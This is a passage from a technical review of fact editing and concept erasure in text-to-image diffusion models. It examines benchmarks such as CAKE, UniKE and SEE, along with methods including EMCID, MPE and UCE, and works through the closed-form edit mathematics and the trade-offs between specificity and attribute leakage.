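Gu and colleagues conclude that weight edits link one phrase to one result and don't generalize to the underlying knowledge. The low scores support this, but rewording causes only a small part of EMCID's drop. Its score falls 34 points when a prompt adds a setting to the exact phrase it edited, and only 9 more when the wording changes as well. Under the last-token argument, rewording should cause the larger drop. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that "president" comes before "States", so its vector can't reflect the edit to that later token, and the denoising network still receives a largely unedited vector for "president". EMCID also fits its new outputs on particular prompts, and the edit may not work in longer ones. ReFACT shows no such drop, but it rarely works even on the original prompt.

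A paraphrase test also assumes that the unedited model treats the two phrases as equivalent, which often isn't true. Xiong and colleagues collected 140 less common names for ordinary things that Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws incorrectly. One is "snowbird", another name for the junco, and they edit the model to link the two. If the unedited model draws different people for "the president of the United States" and "the leader of the United States", there is little reason to expect an edit to one phrase to change the images for the other. Gu and colleagues reviewed the grammar and logic of their entries but mention no check for this. Running both phrases through the unedited model would show which paraphrases are fair to test.

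The Compo scores look surprisingly high. If EMCID's two edits succeeded independently at its generality rate of 48%, both would work in about 24% of images, yet its Compo score is 41%. For ReFACT, the same calculation gives 18%, but its score is 36%. Perhaps the threshold passes some images that show only one of the two men. Extra words such as "hiking in the mountains" make it easier to pass, and Stable Diffusion may have trouble drawing two specific people even when a prompt names them, which would lower the threshold. A judge that checks for each man separately would show whether this is happening.

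The weight edits do worst on specificity. After an EMCID edit, only one in five images from prompts such as "flag of the United States" still passes. On RoAD, EMCID's specificity is 84% and ReFACT's is 89%. RoAD's negative prompts are usually names or other titles, such as "Prince Harry", while CAKE's often repeat words from the edited phrase. A large overlap s at the shared token would explain the low pass rate, though Gu and colleagues don't test this directly.

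### Many edits in one model

A model can hold many edits even if each prompt mentions at most one of them. Arad and colleagues made 90 ReFACT edits in sequence, alternating between TIMED and RoAD, and found that they worked almost as well as single edits. Gu and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance. The table shows the overall CAKE score when the model holds the edits from several entries at once.

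| Method | 1 entry | 10 | 50 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ReFACT | 35.2 | 27.8 | 21.6 | 20.2 |
| EMCID | 41.9 | 33.5 | 29.3 | 25.9 |
| MPE | 77.2 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 74.8 |

CAKE is harder than RoAD, but ReFACT also fell from 57 to 37 on RoAD when Gu and colleagues applied all of its edits. Arad and colleagues used a more lenient forced choice, which may explain part of the disagreement.

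### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

MPE (Memory-based Prompt Editing) stores each edit as a pair of phrases, such as "the president of the United States" and "Tim Cook". When a prompt arrives, the retrieval model Contriever finds the stored phrase closest to it. The language model GPT-3.5 checks whether the prompt mentions that role in any form. If it does, GPT-3.5 replaces the role with the new name, and the search starts again with the remaining edits. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the generator as it stands. "The U.S. president eating strawberries" should therefore become "Tim Cook eating strawberries".

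This makes MPE an automated version of the oracle. The scoring favors MPE because a correct rewrite is the same prompt that generated the ideal images used to set the threshold. Such a rewrite should pass about 97% of the time, so most of MPE's failures must come from the rewriting. Its 63% on KgeMap implies that GPT-3.5 recognized a bit under two thirds of the paraphrases. Its 71% on specificity implies that GPT-3.5 wrongly rewrote about a quarter of the prompts it should have left alone. For example, it turned the American flag into Tim Cook. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would presumably do much better at both recognizing paraphrases and leaving unrelated prompts alone.

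Contriever causes few of the errors. With all the edits in memory, it retrieved the right edit for 96.3% of KgeMap prompts and 91.7% of Compo prompts, and it made no mistakes on the easier tests.

MPE's success shows that Stable Diffusion can draw the desired pictures when a prompt names the person, and that the weight edits fail to connect the role to the name. *EruDiff* (2026) describes a similar weakness in unedited models, which follow explicit prompts well but fail on prompts that require world knowledge. MPE's lead over EMCID in the overall score comes from EMCID's poor specificity, not from the paraphrase and two-fact tests. Without those two tests, the lead would grow from 35 points to 41.

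MPE also does not replace weight editing for every purpose. The old fact stays in the weights, so anyone who runs the generator without the rewriting step gets the old president. That may not matter to a company that controls its own image service, but it makes MPE unsuitable for removing an artist's style from a model that others can download. Gu and colleagues also warn that an attacker could insert false entries into the memory.

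### From text to pictures

UniKE, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, tests whether an edit that changes a model's text output also changes the images it generates. For example, an edit might change the model's completion of "The color of the apple is" from "red" to "blue". The image prompt then mentions an apple but no color, and a judge model checks whether the apple in the image is blue.

Of UniKE's 2,971 edit subjects, 2,007 are relations, such as a person's occupation or a building's location, mostly taken from older benchmarks for language models. The other 964 are attributes (color, material, shape, size and pattern), tested in up to four stages. For example, an edit that gives peacocks a floral pattern is tested first on a peacock against a plain background, then on one in a tropical garden, then on a scene with several interacting subjects, and finally on a scarf inspired by a peacock.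 With these stages, the benchmark has 5,535 test cases.

Gao and colleagues tested three editors from language-model research (MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit) on three models (Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2), letting the edits accumulate in each model. The table shows results, in percent, for the editor with the best image results on each model.

| Model and editor | Correct in text | Correct in image | Reasoning states the new fact | Correct in image after reasoning |
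|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1, PMET | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B, PMET | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2, AlphaEdit | 76.4 | 11.5 | 58.9 | 17.9 |

The paper's main comparison is between about 92% success in text and at most 18.5% in images, but these figures come from different models and different sets of edits. The 92% is for relation edits in OmniGen2, where only 13% of the images were correct. The model and editor that reached 18.5% in images scored 76% in text. The gap is very large in both cases, although the text test is lenient because it checks only the first token of the answer.

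The overall scores also seem to include only the first, easiest stage of the attribute edits. Text success fell by about 70% from the first stage to the second, even though the prompts still named the object and the attribute. For example, "The pattern on the plumage of the peacock is" became a sentence about the peacock's feathers in its natural habitat. With a drop that large, an average over all four stages could not reach the 55% text score reported for attribute edits in Ovis-U1. These edits depend heavily on the wording of the sentence used to make them, much as EMCID's do on CAKE.

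The last two columns of the table come from a second test, in which the edited model first writes out facts about the subject and what they imply for the picture, then generates the image from this text and the original prompt. This raised the overall image score for every combination of model and editor, by 18.6 points for Ovis-U1 with PMET but by less than one point for BLIP3o-4B with the same editor. The written reasoning depended less on exact wording. The share of these texts that stated the new attribute fell by only about a tenth from the first stage to the second, so many of the edits that seemed lost were still in the model.

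Even so, many images were wrong even though the model had stated the new fact in its reasoning. In Ovis-U1, 54% of the reasoning texts stated the fact but only 28% of the images showed it, so the generator presumably can't draw some of these things. Shape was the hardest attribute, and a cube-shaped watermelon may be difficult to draw however the prompt describes it. Size was the easiest, because the picture includes a familiar object for comparison. Among relations, occupation was the easiest, since a uniform or a tool can show it, while the creator of a work is rarely visible. The main results don't include an oracle that receives the correct description directly, so it is unclear how much of the 18.5% is due to failed edits rather than the generators' limits.

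Gao and colleagues also measured how far the edit changes the signal that reaches the image generator, using one minus the cosine similarity between the signal's average vector before and after the edit, over 100 PMET edits. Reasoning raised this distance from 0.018 to 0.154 for Ovis-U1, from 0.031 to 0.064 for BLIP3o-4B, and from 0.018 to 0.092 for OmniGen2. Ovis-U1 passes its text vectors through a fixed matrix that reduces 4,096 dimensions to 1,536 and keeps only about 35% of the edit's squared size. These measurements fit the finding that Ovis-U1 gained most from reasoning. But the larger distances partly reflect the extra text, which would shift the average even if it left out the new fact. A comparison with an unedited model that also reasons first would separate the two effects.

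The problem also exists in the other direction, from images to text. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught such models new knowledge by training them to generate images, then questioned them in text. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, they report that the models could use only part of the knowledge from the pictures in their answers. Further training that linked pictures and answers for some subjects improved the answers about the others. On average, training examples that mixed images with text worked better than text alone.

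## Removal under composition and category membership

An edit that removes a concept has to work on every prompt that could produce the concept, and someone has to decide which prompts those are. Removing "vehicle" should presumably remove cars, because every picture of a car shows a vehicle. Removing "car" should remove red cars. But "cat" can mean the pet or the whole cat family, and an edit could be meant to remove either.

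Suppose a model edited to remove cats still draws tigers accurately. This is a failure of generalization if the goal was to remove the whole cat family, but good specificity if the goal was to remove only house cats. If a test has five prompts for house cats and five for tigers, and the model draws all of the tigers but none of the house cats, it scores 50% on generalization when tigers count as cats, and 100% on both generalization and specificity when they don't. Evaluators therefore have to set the scope of the removal before they score any images, or they can pick the scope that favors their method.

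### Where a removed concept ends

Published tests differ on which related concepts should be removed along with the target. Saha and colleagues use a hierarchy in which removing a concept should also remove everything below it. For each of 50 concepts, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, had a language model list phrases that should be removed with it and close concepts that should stay. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *SELECT*, also use a list of closely related concepts. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, want to preserve the broader concept above the target, so their model should still be able to draw a bird after many bird species are removed.

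| Source | Removed | Should go too | Should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | car | red car, large car | bus, truck, fork |
| Amara and colleagues | cat | kitten, tabby | tiger, cheetah |
| Xue and colleagues | dog | puppy, Chihuahua, guide dog | cat, pig, coyote |
| Zhang and colleagues | cat | house cat, feline | lion, tiger |
| Tu and colleagues | jay, macaw, bald eagle | – | bird |

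*SELECT* requires an edit to remove "feline" but keep lions and tigers, which is hard to defend because both are felines. Similarly, for dogs, it requires removing "canine" but keeping wolves. An edit that truly removed "feline" would score badly on the animals to keep.

Xue and colleagues show that removing every concept within a set distance of the target in CLIP's text space does not work. "Dog" lies 0.419 from "cat" and 0.466 from "pig", but 0.533 from "service dog" and 0.539 from "guide dog", so any radius that includes guide dogs also includes cats and pigs.

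A hierarchy avoids this problem, but *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) points out that one is available only in some domains, such as everyday objects. Someone who removes Van Gogh's style still has to decide whether a generic Post-Impressionist landscape counts as an example of that style.

### How SEE works

The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE), by Saha and colleagues, covers 79 objects, which are all the MS-COCO categories except "person". They fall into 11 superclasses, such as vehicle, animal and food. The prompts vary an object's size (small, medium or large), color (red, green or blue) and material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Each attribute can also be absent, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car". The benchmark has 5,056 prompts in total, and testing one model with four images per prompt takes 20,224 images.

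The erase set consists of the target and everything below it in the hierarchy. For "cup", that means the word itself and 63 variants such as "large blue metallic cup". The preserve set contains everything else, which for "cup" means the other 78 objects and their variants. The target can also be a variant such as "red car", in which case "red bus" belongs to the preserve set.

Accuracy is the share of images in which a judge model detects the concept, so it should be low on the erase set and high on the preserve set. The judges were CLIP, used as a classifier, and three question-answering models (Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2), whose results mostly agreed to within about two points.

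The benchmark evaluates six removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE and RECE are closed-form edits, and RECE also searches for inputs that still bring the concept back and suppresses them. MACE combines a closed-form edit with a small trained module for each concept. SPM trains small adapters. ESD and AdvUnlearn fine-tune the model, and AdvUnlearn uses adversarial prompts to do so. The paper's limitations section describes all six methods as closed-form, which is wrong for at least SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn.

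None of the six used causal tracing or a search like LocoGen's to choose layers, so their results describe concept removal in general and are only indirect evidence about edits at a located site.

### Variants, neighbors and subclasses

The table gives accuracy in percent, with CLIP as the judge. The last column, an average over the 11 superclasses, comes from a separate test in which the edit removes a superclass such as "vehicle" and the prompts name its members, such as "car" or "red car".

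| Model | Kind of method | Erase set | Preserve set | Members of a removed superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 92.7 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| UCE | closed-form | 30.0 | 66.9 | 84.2 |
| RECE | closed-form | 23.1 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| MACE | mixed | 28.7 | 55.5 | 81.3 |
| SPM | adapters | 34.4 | 53.3 | 83.3 |
| ESD | fine-tuned | 32.8 | 53.9 | 84.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | fine-tuned | 24.7 | 54.9 | 83.4 |

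Across all four judges, accuracy fell to between 23% and 35% on the erase set and to between 53% and 68% on the preserve set. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 gave similar results for the four methods tested on them. Closed-form and fine-tuned methods did not differ sharply.

On the erase set, removal worked best for the target itself and got worse with each added attribute. In one example, every method removed the bird for the prompt "bird" but still drew one for "red bird". This may be partly because attributes come before the noun and so change CLIP's vector for "car", which weakens an edit tied to the vector of plain "car". A setting added after the noun would not change that vector. Prompts with two or three attributes also dominate the averages, making up 54 of the 64 prompts per object. Few users will ask for something as specific as a small green rubber cup, so an average weighted by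 real use would probably show better removal.

Some objects seem much easier to remove than others partly because the unedited model had lower accuracy on them to begin with. UCE reduced accuracy from 37.3% to 9.5% for forks and from 95.3% to 34.5% for cars. These are relative drops of about three quarters and two thirds, a much smaller gap than the one between the final scores. For SPM the contrast is real, because it left accuracy for cars at 81.3%.

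The losses on the preserve set were greatest for concepts near the target, a pattern that the next section takes up. Removing "cup" lowered accuracy on "wine glass" from 91% to between 41% and 47%. After the removal of "blue couch", no method could draw a blue chair. But the average is also surprisingly low, given that most of the preserve set has nothing to do with the target. Other studies of UCE disagree widely about the damage:

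| Source | Target still drawn | Phrases that should go with it | Concepts to keep, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara and colleagues, similar objects | 41.8 | 68.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
| Saha and colleagues | – | 30.0 | 92.2 | 66.9 |
| Xue and colleagues, objects | 1.3 | 8.4 | 80.6 | 14.6 |

UCE appears to do little damage in one study and severe damage in another. The studies used different prompts and judges, but UCE also did more damage where it removed more, which suggests that the edits differed in strength. A preserve score is therefore hard to interpret without the removal score from the same run.

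The superclass test gives the strongest evidence against these methods. Removing "vehicle", "animal" or "food" left accuracy on their members between 88% and 95%, barely below the unedited model's. With UCE, accuracy on animals rose from 92.6% to 94.8%. Accuracy stayed above 80% for all six methods in seven of the 11 superclasses. The methods did better on "kitchen" and "indoor", where accuracy fell to between 57% and 66%.

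Some superclasses don't make sense as targets, though. MS-COCO classifies benches as "outdoor" and clocks as "indoor", but no one would expect removing "outdoor" from a generator to remove benches. Vehicles, animals and food are fairer tests, and the failure is clear in those categories.

The contrast between 23–35% for variants and 81–84% for members of a superclass fits an edit that acts mainly on a word, since "small red car" contains the word "car" but "car" doesn't contain "vehicle". Wei and colleagues tested this more directly with the same 79 objects, plus celebrities, styles and other targets. They prompted five edited models with synonyms and with descriptions that avoid the name, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. Most methods were noticeably worse at removing the target on these prompts than on prompts that named it, and the dog description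 produced dogs again.

Looking up a category's members in a word database solves much of the problem. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and edits the encoded prompt during generation. Its method, HGSS, looks up the prompt's words in WordNet, a database of word relations. If the target is "mammal" and the prompt mentions a poodle, HGSS subtracts "poodle". An extra rule stops it from treating a baseball bat as a mammal. With HGSS, members of a removed superclass still appeared in 10.0% of images, compared with 29.5% for an earlier version that relied on CLIP similarity. A weight edit could presumably use the same word list, but it would have to make many more changes to the model.

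### Attribute leakage

Attribute leakage occurs when a removed object's attribute appears on something else in the picture. After removing "couch", Saha and colleagues tested for leakage with prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". The judge checked for both a blue couch and a blue potted plant.

In the unedited model, CLIP detected the attribute on the target in 92% of images and on the other object in 35%. After the edits, it detected the attribute on the target in 24% to 33% of images and on the other object in 52% to 61%. The highest leakage measured by any judge was 62%, and leakage was lowest with UCE and highest with SPM.

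The table breaks down the benchmark's results by attribute for four of the methods. It shows how often, in percent, CLIP found the attribute on the object that should have stayed unchanged.

| Attribute | Unedited | UCE | RECE | MACE | SPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 55.3 | 66.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 73.2 |
| Color | 20.4 | 50.1 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| Material | 30.2 | 39.8 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 60.3 |

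They conclude that size leaks most, but it was already at 55% before any edit. Color increases by 25 to 30 points and size by only 11 to 21. Size is also hard to judge from a picture. A donut alone in the frame may look large because there is no couch beside it.

Color leakage increases substantially, but this doesn't show that the edit damaged the model's ability to match attributes to objects. Once the couch is gone, the plant is the only object left for "blue" to describe. An undamaged model might also apply the color to the plant if the prompt included a color with no object for it.

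A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Let t be the share of images that still show the target with its attribute, b the leakage rate in those images, and a the rate in all the others. The overall leakage is then

L = tb + (1 − t)a

If the edit left binding intact, b should stay near the unedited model's 35%. UCE has t = 0.32 and L = 0.52, which gives a = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.74 for SPM and values in between for the other methods. So if an unedited model colored the plant in 60% to 74% of the images where the couch was missing, the stray adjective alone would account for the whole increase.

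Saha and colleagues compare the edited models with the unedited one on the full prompt, which includes the couch, so their baseline can't show whether leakage is damage. A better control would give the unedited model the same prompt with the word "couch" blanked out. Dai and colleagues produce such prompts as a reference for HGSS by replacing the target's tokens with CLIP's padding token and encoding the prompt again. If the edit replaces couches with something specific, a second control should name that replacement instead. Leakage in the edited model beyond what appears in these controls would be evidence of damage.

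The edited model should also be tested on prompts with two objects that weren't removed. After the removal of "couch", for example, the prompt could ask for a blue chair and a potted plant. If the chair is still there but the plant is blue more often than in the unedited model, that would suggest a general loss of binding. The judge should also check for the attribute when the prompt doesn't mention it, because a potted plant can be green without any leakage.

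Judging by some of the published numbers, the stray adjective may not explain all of the leakage. If it did, the methods that removed the target most often should also leak most, but RECE, which left the fewest targets, leaked less than SPM, which left the most. The differences are small, however, and the comparison covers only six methods.

Removing "couch" from prompts for a large couch and a donut is a more telling case. CLIP still found a large couch in 58% to 66% of the images, and it found a large donut in 74% to 83%, up from 32% before the edit. If both figures come from the same images, at least 37% of them must have contained both a large couch and a large donut, for every method. That exceeds the original 32%, so leakage increased even in images that still had a couch for "large" to describe. However, this is only one pair of objects, and size is the hardest attribute to judge.

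HGSS reduced leakage to 38%, close to the unedited model's 35%, but its accuracy on concepts it should preserve was only 30%. Dai and colleagues warn that they built this preserve set differently, so the figure isn't comparable with the 53% to 67% for weight edits. The low accuracy still matters for interpreting the leakage score, because leakage, such as a plant turning blue, can't occur if the second object is missing from the image. Leakage tests should also report how often that object appears.

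### Attention maps and repeated removal

A cross-attention map shows which parts of the picture draw on a given word. When Saha and colleagues removed "bench" from a picture of a wooden bench and a bird, the map for "wooden" moved to the bird, and the bird came out wooden. The result would look the same whether the edit had damaged binding, the matching of attributes to objects, or had merely left the adjective without an object.

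They also measured how widely attention for the word naming the target spread over the image. Attention was more scattered for methods that often failed to remove the target than for methods that succeeded. This is odd because attention in an unedited model normally scatters when an object is missing.

One possible explanation is that changing mainly the values can remove the couch while the keys still direct the word to its usual place. When a couch appears despite scattered attention, other tokens, such as the end-of-sequence token, may be supplying it. Both suggestions are untested. The evidence is a correlation, and nobody changed the attention to see whether removal improved.

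In another experiment, the same researchers removed all the variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Removing them one at a time worked much better than removing them all at once. When all 63 variants were removed at once, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. When they were removed one by one, none of the models drew a teddy bear in the example shown, though those edited with RECE and MACE still drew something like a couch.

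For closed-form edits, the penalty on changing the weights would create such a gap by itself. Suppose, as a simplification, that all n variants have the same input vector k, and let r = ‖k‖²/λ. From the formula for these edits, the share of the old output that remains is

all at once: 1 / (1 + nr)  one by one: 1 / (1 + r)ⁿ

With r = 0.1 and n = 63, about 14% of the old output remains after a simultaneous edit and 0.2% after 63 separate ones. The penalty in each new edit is relative to the weights left by the previous one, so the model can drift much farther from the original.

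The same drift makes damage to other concepts more likely. The paper reports no preserve accuracy for this experiment, so step-by-step removal may be no more precise than a single edit with a smaller λ. A fair comparison would adjust the simultaneous edit until both versions left equally few couches, then measure how much each damaged other concepts.

### Choosing what replaces the target

Many removal methods redirect the target to another concept, called the anchor, and the choice of anchor affects how far the removal spreads. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses a language model to choose the target's immediate parent category as the anchor, or a clearly different concept if there is no good parent. Under this rule, "corgi" would become "dog". But a corgi is a dog, so the edited model could still draw a corgi and match the anchor.

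*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares seven anchors for each target, including a synonym, the parent category, unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. Erasure preserved other concepts best when the anchor was closely related to the target but not a synonym.

*SELECT* develops this idea by recommending a sibling as the anchor, meaning a concept with the same parent as the target but different defining features. Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of anchor on ten targets, including cats and the Eiffel Tower, using the same removal method throughout. The figures below are percentage drops in a score for how strongly the concept appears in the images, not shares of images.

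| Anchor | Example for "cat" | Drop for the target | Drop for close concepts | Drop for random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | kitten | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Looks similar | tiger | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Generic or empty | animal | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Sibling | rabbit | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated | chair | 25.3 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

Sibling anchors removed more of the target concept than generic anchors and did slightly less harm to close concepts. Unrelated anchors removed even more but did about twice as much harm. Sibling anchors had the best ratio, with 6.8 points of removal per point of harm to close concepts, compared with 5.6 for unrelated anchors. This advantage is modest, and someone who needs a concept removed regardless of the harm to close concepts might still choose an unrelated anchor.

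To find an anchor, *SELECT* has a language model propose siblings. It discards those that call up the same associations as the target, then picks the one that fits most naturally into the target's place in a sentence. The anchor for "cat" is "dog", for "garbage truck" it is "excavator", and for "Spider-Man" it is "Batman". *SELECT* adds the best remaining siblings to a list of concepts that the edit must preserve.

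Zhang and colleagues used SPEED, a closed-form method, to remove nine objects and generated 200 images for each test condition. The target appeared in 98.3% of the unedited model's images. This fell to 35.6% with the fixed anchor "ground" and to 0.5% with *SELECT*. For synonyms, accuracy was 44.1% with "ground" and 7.6% with *SELECT*. Accuracy for close concepts was similar under both, at 91.6% with "ground" and 92.5% with *SELECT*.

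"Ground" was a weak baseline, since it left the cat in 92% of images. The comparison also changes both the anchor and the list of concepts to preserve. For "cat", the fixed anchors came with a list of unrelated things, such as pianos and toasters, while *SELECT* preserved lions and tigers. Some of *SELECT*'s advantage on close concepts may therefore come from the list instead of the anchor. The synonyms for "dog" were "domestic dog", "canine" and "pet dog", with no breeds, so the results don't show whether erasing "dog" also removes poodles.

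Lists alone can help with both removal and preservation. CRCE extends ESD's training with lists of phrases to remove and concepts to keep, and Xue and colleagues tested it on entries not used in training. For objects, the model still drew 26.3% of the phrases that should disappear with the target, down from 39.9% under ESD. It drew 79.6% of the concepts that should stay, up from 69.9% and close to the unedited model's 80.6%. Removal is still incomplete, but making an edit stronger or weaker usually can't improve both measures.

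Broad targets also seem harder to remove than narrow ones. Zhang and colleagues copied cross-attention layers one at a time from a model edited with SPEED into the unedited model and measured how much each layer weakened the target. For objects, the effect was spread over the equivalent of about ten of the 16 layers. It was more spread out for "dog" than for "corgi", and objects whose effects were more spread out tended to survive removal better (a correlation of 0.40). An edit limited to two or three layers may therefore work better for removing a single breed than a whole species. However, this method locates where SPEED's edit acts, which may not be where the unedited model stores the concept.

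When there are many targets, a list of concepts to keep may include some of them. For example, the sibling concepts of one celebrity are other celebrities, who may be the next targets. For this reason, *SELECT* used no sibling lists in its large tests of celebrities and styles.

Removing members of a category can also degrade the parent category. Tu and colleagues show examples in which Stable Diffusion gets visibly worse at drawing "person" as they remove more celebrities. To prevent this, they limit which inputs the edit can affect. The edit adds a product of two matrices, AB, to a layer's weights, so an input x changes the output by ABx. They fix B in advance so that Bx is close to zero for inputs that represent "person", and train only A. The edit can then hardly affect a plain "person", whatever values A takes, but it can use only the part of a celebrity's vector that isn't shared with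 people in general.

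## Damage to neighboring concepts

Edits tend to do the most damage to concepts that resemble the target, such as wine glasses after the removal of "cup". Much of this pattern follows from the formula behind closed-form edits. Resemblance doesn't explain all of the damage, however, since the models that Saha and colleagues edited also struggled with "red clock" after the removal of "large bed".

### How far a neighbor moves

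Suppose an edit has a single input vector k of length 1. Let d be the change that the editor wants in the output for k, such as the difference between an ordinary dog and a green one. The formula then changes the output for any other embedding x by

Wx − W₀x = d (k · x) / (1 + λ)

Every embedding that overlaps with k moves along the same line, d, and only the distance varies. If x also has length 1, the overlap k · x is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cat whose embedding lies close to the dog's therefore also turns green, but less strongly than the dog. The table gives each movement as a fraction of d.

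| Penalty λ | Target | Neighbor, cosine 0.8 | Neighbor, cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 73% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 25% |

These percentages come from worked examples with invented cosines, not from measurements in any of the papers. They show that a larger λ protects the neighbor only by weakening the edit. The closer neighbor moves 80% as far as the target at every λ, so in this simple case changing λ alone does not make the edit more selective.

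Adjusting λ could still help if pictures change abruptly. Suppose an animal turns visibly green once its output has moved 60% of the way. At λ = 0.4, the dog moves 71% and the closer neighbor 57%, so only the dog turns green. This may be one reason the best λ differs so much from edit to edit.

The calculation covers one token and one linear map, but a real prompt has several tokens, and TIME changes a key matrix and a value matrix in each of 16 layers. Changes to the keys also pass through the softmax function, which can amplify or mask them. The calculation also assumes embeddings of length 1, which real embeddings don't have. For a vector of length L, the result depends on λ/L², so the λ values in the table can't be compared directly with TIME's.

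### TIME's penalty in practice

Orgad and colleagues tested eight values of λ on the eight TIMED entries they had set aside for tuning. The table shows five of these values, for edits to both matrices with the added "A photo of" prompts.

| λ | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

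From the smallest to the largest of these λ values, generalization falls by 35 points and specificity rises by only 9. Up to λ = 10,000, generalization falls by 18 points and specificity rises by about one point, a gain within the noise for eight entries. This is consistent with a penalty that weakens the edit everywhere. It doesn't confirm the fixed ratio, because the scores count the images on each side of a boundary and don't measure how far each image moved.

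Varying λ between 0.1 and 10 makes almost no difference, so the squared embedding lengths, summed over tokens and prompts, are probably in the hundreds or more.

The same experiment suggests two ways to protect neighboring concepts that lose less generalization per point of specificity gained than changing λ does. Editing only the value matrices at λ = 0.1 lowers generalization by 8 points and raises specificity by 4. Leaving out the extra prompts lowers generalization by 7.6 points and raises specificity by 2.4. With so few entries, though, the differences may not hold up.

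Orgad and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an edit that puts cows on a beach. With a small λ, the edit also puts goats on the beach, while with a large λ it does not affect goats but fails to move cows in paintings.

### Lists of concepts to preserve

A more direct remedy is to name the concepts that should stay unchanged. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced UCE, which replaces TIME's general penalty with a list of preserved inputs pⱼ. It minimizes

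Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W pⱼ − W₀ pⱼ‖²

The first sum is the same as in TIME. The second measures how far the outputs for the listed concepts stray from their old values. The solution is

W = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀pⱼpⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the vectors kᵢ and pⱼ together span the embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A short list can't do that, so UCE adds 768 artificial inputs, one along each coordinate axis. If the preserve list contains only these inputs, each weighted by λ, UCE becomes TIME. In that sense, TIME also has a preserve list, but its entries don't correspond to particular words.

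A list protects the concepts on it, but it can make things worse for others. Take a target k, a listed neighbor x and an unlisted concept y, all of length 1. If the edit has to move k all the way while keeping x exactly where it was, the smallest weight change that does this moves y by the following share of d:

(k · y − (k · x)(x · y)) / (1 − (k · x)²)

With k · x = 0.8, k · y = 0.5 and x · y = 0.1, this comes to 0.42 / 0.36, or 117%, compared with 50% without the list. The next table adds a softer version, in which x has the same weight as the target and λ is 0.1. The numbers are again worked examples for one token and one linear map.

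| Setting | Target k | Listed neighbor x | Unlisted concept y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list, λ close to 0 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| x held exactly, λ close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 117% |
| No list, λ = 0.1 | 91% | 73% | 45% |
| x on the list, λ = 0.1 | 81% | 14% | 82% |

This happens because keeping x fixed limits the edit to the part of k perpendicular to x, which has a length of only 0.6. Moving the target therefore takes a larger change along that direction, and y lies mostly along it too.

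The outcome reverses if y resembles the listed concept. With x · y = 0.6 instead of 0.1, y moves only 6%. Listing Monet might therefore protect Renoir but expose a painter who resembles Van Gogh in some way that Monet doesn't. A fair test of a preserve list must include neighboring concepts that aren't on the list.

Gandikota and colleagues ran such a test with artists whom they neither erased nor listed. They compared images from the unedited and edited models using LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look. Identical images score 0. UCE changed the images for these artists less than three fine-tuning methods did, and the interference was minimal when it erased 50 artists or fewer.

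They also varied the number of artists they preserved. They erased ten random artists, preserved up to 1,500 others, and measured the change in 100 artists who were in neither group. With at least 500 preserved artists, there was almost no interference. That fits the calculation, because a list that long probably includes someone similar to almost any painter. But preserving 500 different artists also constrains the edit across a large part of a 768-dimensional space, which could weaken the removal. The plot covers only the held-out artists, so it doesn't show whether the ten targets were still erased.

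LPIPS can also mislead here, because the edited model may respond to the same seed with a different composition that is just as good a Monet, and this would raise the score. A low score is reassuring, but a high one could mean either harmless variation or a lost style.

For objects, UCE did well without any list. When it removed one of ten ImageNet classes, average accuracy on that class fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. ESD lowered accuracy on the other nine to 63.2%. However, the classes have little in common; they include a French horn, a golf ball and a tench (a kind of fish). The result shows that UCE spares distant concepts but is weak evidence about close ones.

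### Choosing the neighbors

The test of DiffQuickFix has a similar problem. Basu and colleagues removed one of ten concepts at a time and treated the other nine as surrounding concepts. For Van Gogh, these were four other artists (Monet, Dalí, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann) as well as R2D2, Nemo, Snoopy, "cat" and "grumpy cat". Five of the nine aren't artists, so a nearly unchanged average is easy to achieve.

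The list is also inconsistent. Removing "cat" should remove grumpy cats too, but the test counts an unchanged score for "grumpy cat" as a success. The pictures in Monet's style after removing Van Gogh's are more relevant than the averages, though they are only selected examples.

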